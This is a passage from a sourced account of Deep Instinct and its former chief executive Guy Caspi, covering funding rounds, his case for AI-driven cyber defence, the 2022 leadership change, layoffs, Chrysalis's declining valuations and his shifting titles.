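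In April 2021, Deep Instinct announced a $100 million round led by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Orbach (2021), in *BlackRock leads $100 million investment in Deep Instinct*, named the Tudor Group and Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of the genetic testing company 23andMe, among the new investors. Nvidia and LG did not take part. Orbach put the total raised by then at $200 million, which is close to the $207 million reached by adding the 2020 and 2021 rounds to the $64 million that IVC had counted by July 2019.

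Caspi said the company needed the money mainly to sell more. "To grow in cybersecurity, you need a huge amount of money," he told Bloomberg in *BlackRock, Tudor Group Back Cybersecurity Startup Deep Instinct*. He also told Orbach that BlackRock would take part in another round within nine months, and that Deep Instinct would by then be worth several "unicorns", meaning several billion dollars. BlackRock led the next round, but it came 17 months later, and the announcement did not include a valuation.

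The funding database Crunchbase gives a different figure for 2021, $67 million, in a round led by Chrysalis Investments, a London-listed investment company. This was probably a second instalment. Chrysalis's *Annual Report and Audited Financial Statements* (2025) dates its first investment in Deep Instinct to 6 July 2021, almost eleven weeks after the BlackRock announcement. Chrysalis's *Interim Report and Unaudited Condensed Interim Financial Statements* (2026) gives November 2018 instead, but this looks like a copying error because the same date appears above it for another holding, the travel company Secret Escapes.

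If Crunchbase's $67 million is separate from BlackRock's round, Deep Instinct raised $167 million in 2021. But Calcalist put the company's total funding at $200 million in April 2021 and expected it to reach about $305 million after an $80 million round in 2022, which leaves about $25 million raised in between. Either Calcalist missed some of the July money or Crunchbase's figure includes part of BlackRock's round.

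### Caspi's case for automated defence

As chief executive, Caspi gave talks and wrote articles about the dangers of cyberattacks. In July 2020 he warned that hackers would have a successful year, and he compared the spread of their attacks to Covid-19 and the new defensive technology to a vaccine. In February 2021, Calcalist reported that he had been right, based on his own company's data, in which Deep Instinct had recorded a triple-digit increase in malware.

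He gave a fuller version of the argument in London in March 2022, at a conference that Calcalist organised and Deep Instinct helped to sponsor. He said that known threats are easy to stop, but that attackers keep producing mutations of them and now also use artificial intelligence. Most companies still analyse suspicious files by hand. Calcalist reported that Caspi called this "an irresponsible task when there are half a million new attacks every day". He concluded that companies need AI that prevents attacks.

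He also described the first week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as unprecedented. He compared wipers, which destroy a computer's data, to ballistic missiles, and said hackers around the world were joining the fight on Ukraine's side. He expected such attacks to become more sophisticated and said they were already spreading to other European countries.

The conclusion may be right even though it matches what Deep Instinct sells, but some steps in the argument are weaker than others. The half a million "attacks" are probably new malicious files, since HP gave a similar figure in 2019 of more than 350,000 new malware varieties a day. Many such files are slightly altered copies of the same program, and most never reach a given company. Contrary to Caspi's claim, most companies do not employ hundreds of people to examine files. The volume is a good reason not to write signatures by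 hand, but it does not favour Deep Instinct over rival products, which also used machine learning by 2022.

His claim that attackers use AI, made eight months before the release of ChatGPT, has held up well. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), an article on the security news site CyberScoop, covered a November report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones.

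Israeli security executives have gone further. Boaz Dolev, founder of the security firm ClearSky, warned that AI was gradually taking over large parts of an attack, Hatoni (2026) reported in a Hebrew article for the technology site People and Computers. In *AI-powered cyberattacks outpace security patches, expert warns*, Check Point's chief technology officer, Jonathan Zanger, told The Jerusalem Post that hackers were exploiting flaws faster than ever and that outdated software left much of the internet exposed. Both men, like Caspi, work for companies that sell protection, so the view of the British agency, which has no product to sell, is the more useful test.

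That view supports only part of Caspi's case. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which strengthens the argument for automating the response. But Caspi had also said that attackers were using AI in "unique" ways, and the agency found nothing novel in the attacks. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports prevention, but mostly through ordinary measures such as installing updates promptly and protecting passwords. A program that inspects files can stop malware, but it does little against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and never uses a malicious file.

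Caspi has said much less in public about these questions since he stopped being chief executive. His last prominent talk was "The Era of the Nation State Attack", at another Calcalist conference in New York, where he said that the gaps in defence were growing every week for lack of the right technology. Calcalist's *There is cyber warfare happening everyday* (2022), a short report on the talk, appeared on 19 September and still introduced him as chief executive. The newspaper reported his replacement the same day.

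### The handover to Lane Bess

Bess was already an investor in Deep Instinct and its executive chairman. He had run the security company Palo Alto Networks from 2008 to 2011, before it went public, and was later chief operating officer of Zscaler, another security company, until it went public too. Deep Instinct announced that Bess was taking over immediately and that Caspi would succeed him as chairman and become chief product officer.

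The company did not say why it was changing its chief executive. The announcement stressed Bess's experience and knowledge of the company. Caspi's statement was about the company's mission and did not mention the change.

The same announcement reported $62.5 million in new funding. BlackRock led the round, joined by Chrysalis, Millennium and Unbound. Calcalist's *Deep Instinct raises $62 million from BlackRock and Chrysalis* added that the company expected another $18 million within weeks, for a total of $80 million. The company planned this as its last round before a stock market listing in the following 18 to 24 months, if the markets allowed.

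Deep Instinct was also giving up on small and medium-sized businesses as customers, so it was about to lay off around 30 of its American sales staff. Only 17 months earlier, Caspi had raised $100 million, largely to expand sales in North America. At the same time, the company planned to hire about 60 people for its research and development centre in Tel Aviv, as well as sales staff suited to its new focus.

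Calcalist reported a workforce of about 300, although Caspi had told the London audience in March that the company had 400 employees and more than 3,000 customers. The company had parted with dozens of people several months before the September report. If they left after the London talk, they account for some of the difference, but "dozens" normally means fewer than 100, so Caspi may have rounded up. Either figure is several times the 65 employees the company had in about 2016.

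### Job cuts and the missing listing

Deep Instinct had about 300 employees in July 2023, when it decided to cut 46 jobs, 19 of them in Israel. Calcalist's *Cybersecurity startup Deep Instinct laying off 15% of team* reported that the company would hire only in Europe and the United States afterward. The cuts left about 147 people in Israel and 107 elsewhere.

In April 2025 Deep Instinct laid off around 20 more people after closing some operations. According to Calcalist's *Deep Instinct cuts staff amid strategic shifts*, 180 employees remained, 120 of them in Israel. The workforce outside Israel had therefore fallen from about 107 to 60, despite the plan to hire there. The same article mentions a cut of similar size in April 2023, which may have been a separate round or a mistaken reference to the larger one that July.

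Deep Instinct had not listed when the period set for doing so ended in September 2024. It was still private in March 2026, when Chrysalis Investments counted only two of its holdings, Klarna and Wise, as listed companies. Deep Instinct had meanwhile continued to raise private money. PayPal's investment arm, PayPal Ventures, bought a stake for an undisclosed amount in March 2023, according to the corporate deals database MergerLinks (2023). Chrysalis invested a further £4.6 million in the year to September 2025, which it said was to support a company that was "still loss making", and £1.9 million in the next six months.

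Chrysalis's accounts also give the best available indication of what Deep Instinct is now worth, because Chrysalis, as a listed fund, has to publish an estimate of the value of each holding. By March 2026 it had spent £68.7 million on its Deep Instinct shares.

| Date | Chrysalis's estimate of its stake |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | £41.8 million |
| September 2025 | £26.7 million |
| March 2026 | £7.0 million |

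The last estimate, which is not a sale price, is about a tenth of the cost. Some of the fall reflects lower share prices at comparable companies, which Chrysalis uses to value its holdings, but Chrysalis also blamed Deep Instinct's own results. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of customers' subscriptions, was growing more slowly than Chrysalis had expected when it invested, and Deep Instinct had trouble turning prospects into paying customers. By March 2026 Deep Instinct was cutting costs again. Chrysalis did not say whether this meant more job losses, so the figure of 180 employees may be out of date.

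The business had changed direction by then. In its 2025 report, Chrysalis Investments described a partnership with Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, that gave Deep Instinct access to Amazon's marketplace and customers. One product scans files that customers keep in Amazon's cloud storage. Another, DIANNA, uses generative AI to explain why the main neural network has blocked a file. In 2025, Chrysalis called the partnership a major milestone, but six months later credited it with only "some success".

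Chrysalis is winding down. Since February 2026 its policy has been to sell everything it owns within three years, so it will probably look for a buyer for its Deep Instinct shares. It still held them on 30 June 2026, according to Ticker's fund data page, *Chrysalis Investments Limited*.

### Caspi's titles since 2022

Caspi stayed at Deep Instinct after the handover, but the company and the press have given him several different titles.

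| Date | Titles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | Vice chairman | Deep Instinct, board page |
| September 2022 | Chairman and chief product officer | Deep Instinct, announcement |
| July 2023 | Chairman | Calcalist |
| May 2025 | General manager and chief alliance officer | Calcalist |
| November 2025 | Chairman, chief alliance officer and general manager of the Tel Aviv office | Deep Instinct, leadership page |

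The title of vice chairman probably comes from before the handover, when Bess was chairman. The sources also conflict on which jobs Caspi took in September 2022. The company's leadership page dates all three of his November 2025 titles to that month, and Calcalist's 2025 article does the same for the two it gives. The announcement made at the time, which is better evidence, lists him as chief product officer and does not mention alliances or the Tel Aviv office, so he most likely took on the other two jobs later. A chief alliance officer normally manages partnerships with other companies, but Chrysalis did not mention Caspi in its account of the Amazon deal.

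Two profiles on commercial websites give later dates, though neither is reliable. The recruiting site Stackforce lists Caspi as general manager and "Chief AI & Product R&D Officer" from October 2023 to the present, or about spring 2026 based on its count of months. It gives January 2025 as the end of his chairmanship, but the company's own page still listed him as chairman ten months later. Humantic, a site that profiles people for sales teams, gives October 2025 as the end of his chairmanship and lists him as chief product officer and "CSO", which could mean chief strategy officer or chief security officer.

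Both sites get better-documented dates wrong. Humantic lists Caspi as chief executive until October 2023, more than a year after Bess replaced him. Stackforce says he started in January 2016, but Deep Instinct had introduced him as chief executive in November 2015. Stackforce also lists him as co-founder and chief executive of BunkerSec from January 2013, after eleven months running a company called Exelera, whereas Globes dated his move to BunkerSec to June 2012.

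Humantic's entry for the product and "CSO" job ends in May 2026. Caspi may have left then, but the same profile still lists the job as his current role, so May may be when the site last updated its data. The company last confirmed his position on its November 2025 page, which still listed him as chairman, chief alliance officer and head of the Tel Aviv office. His position in late 2026 is unconfirmed.
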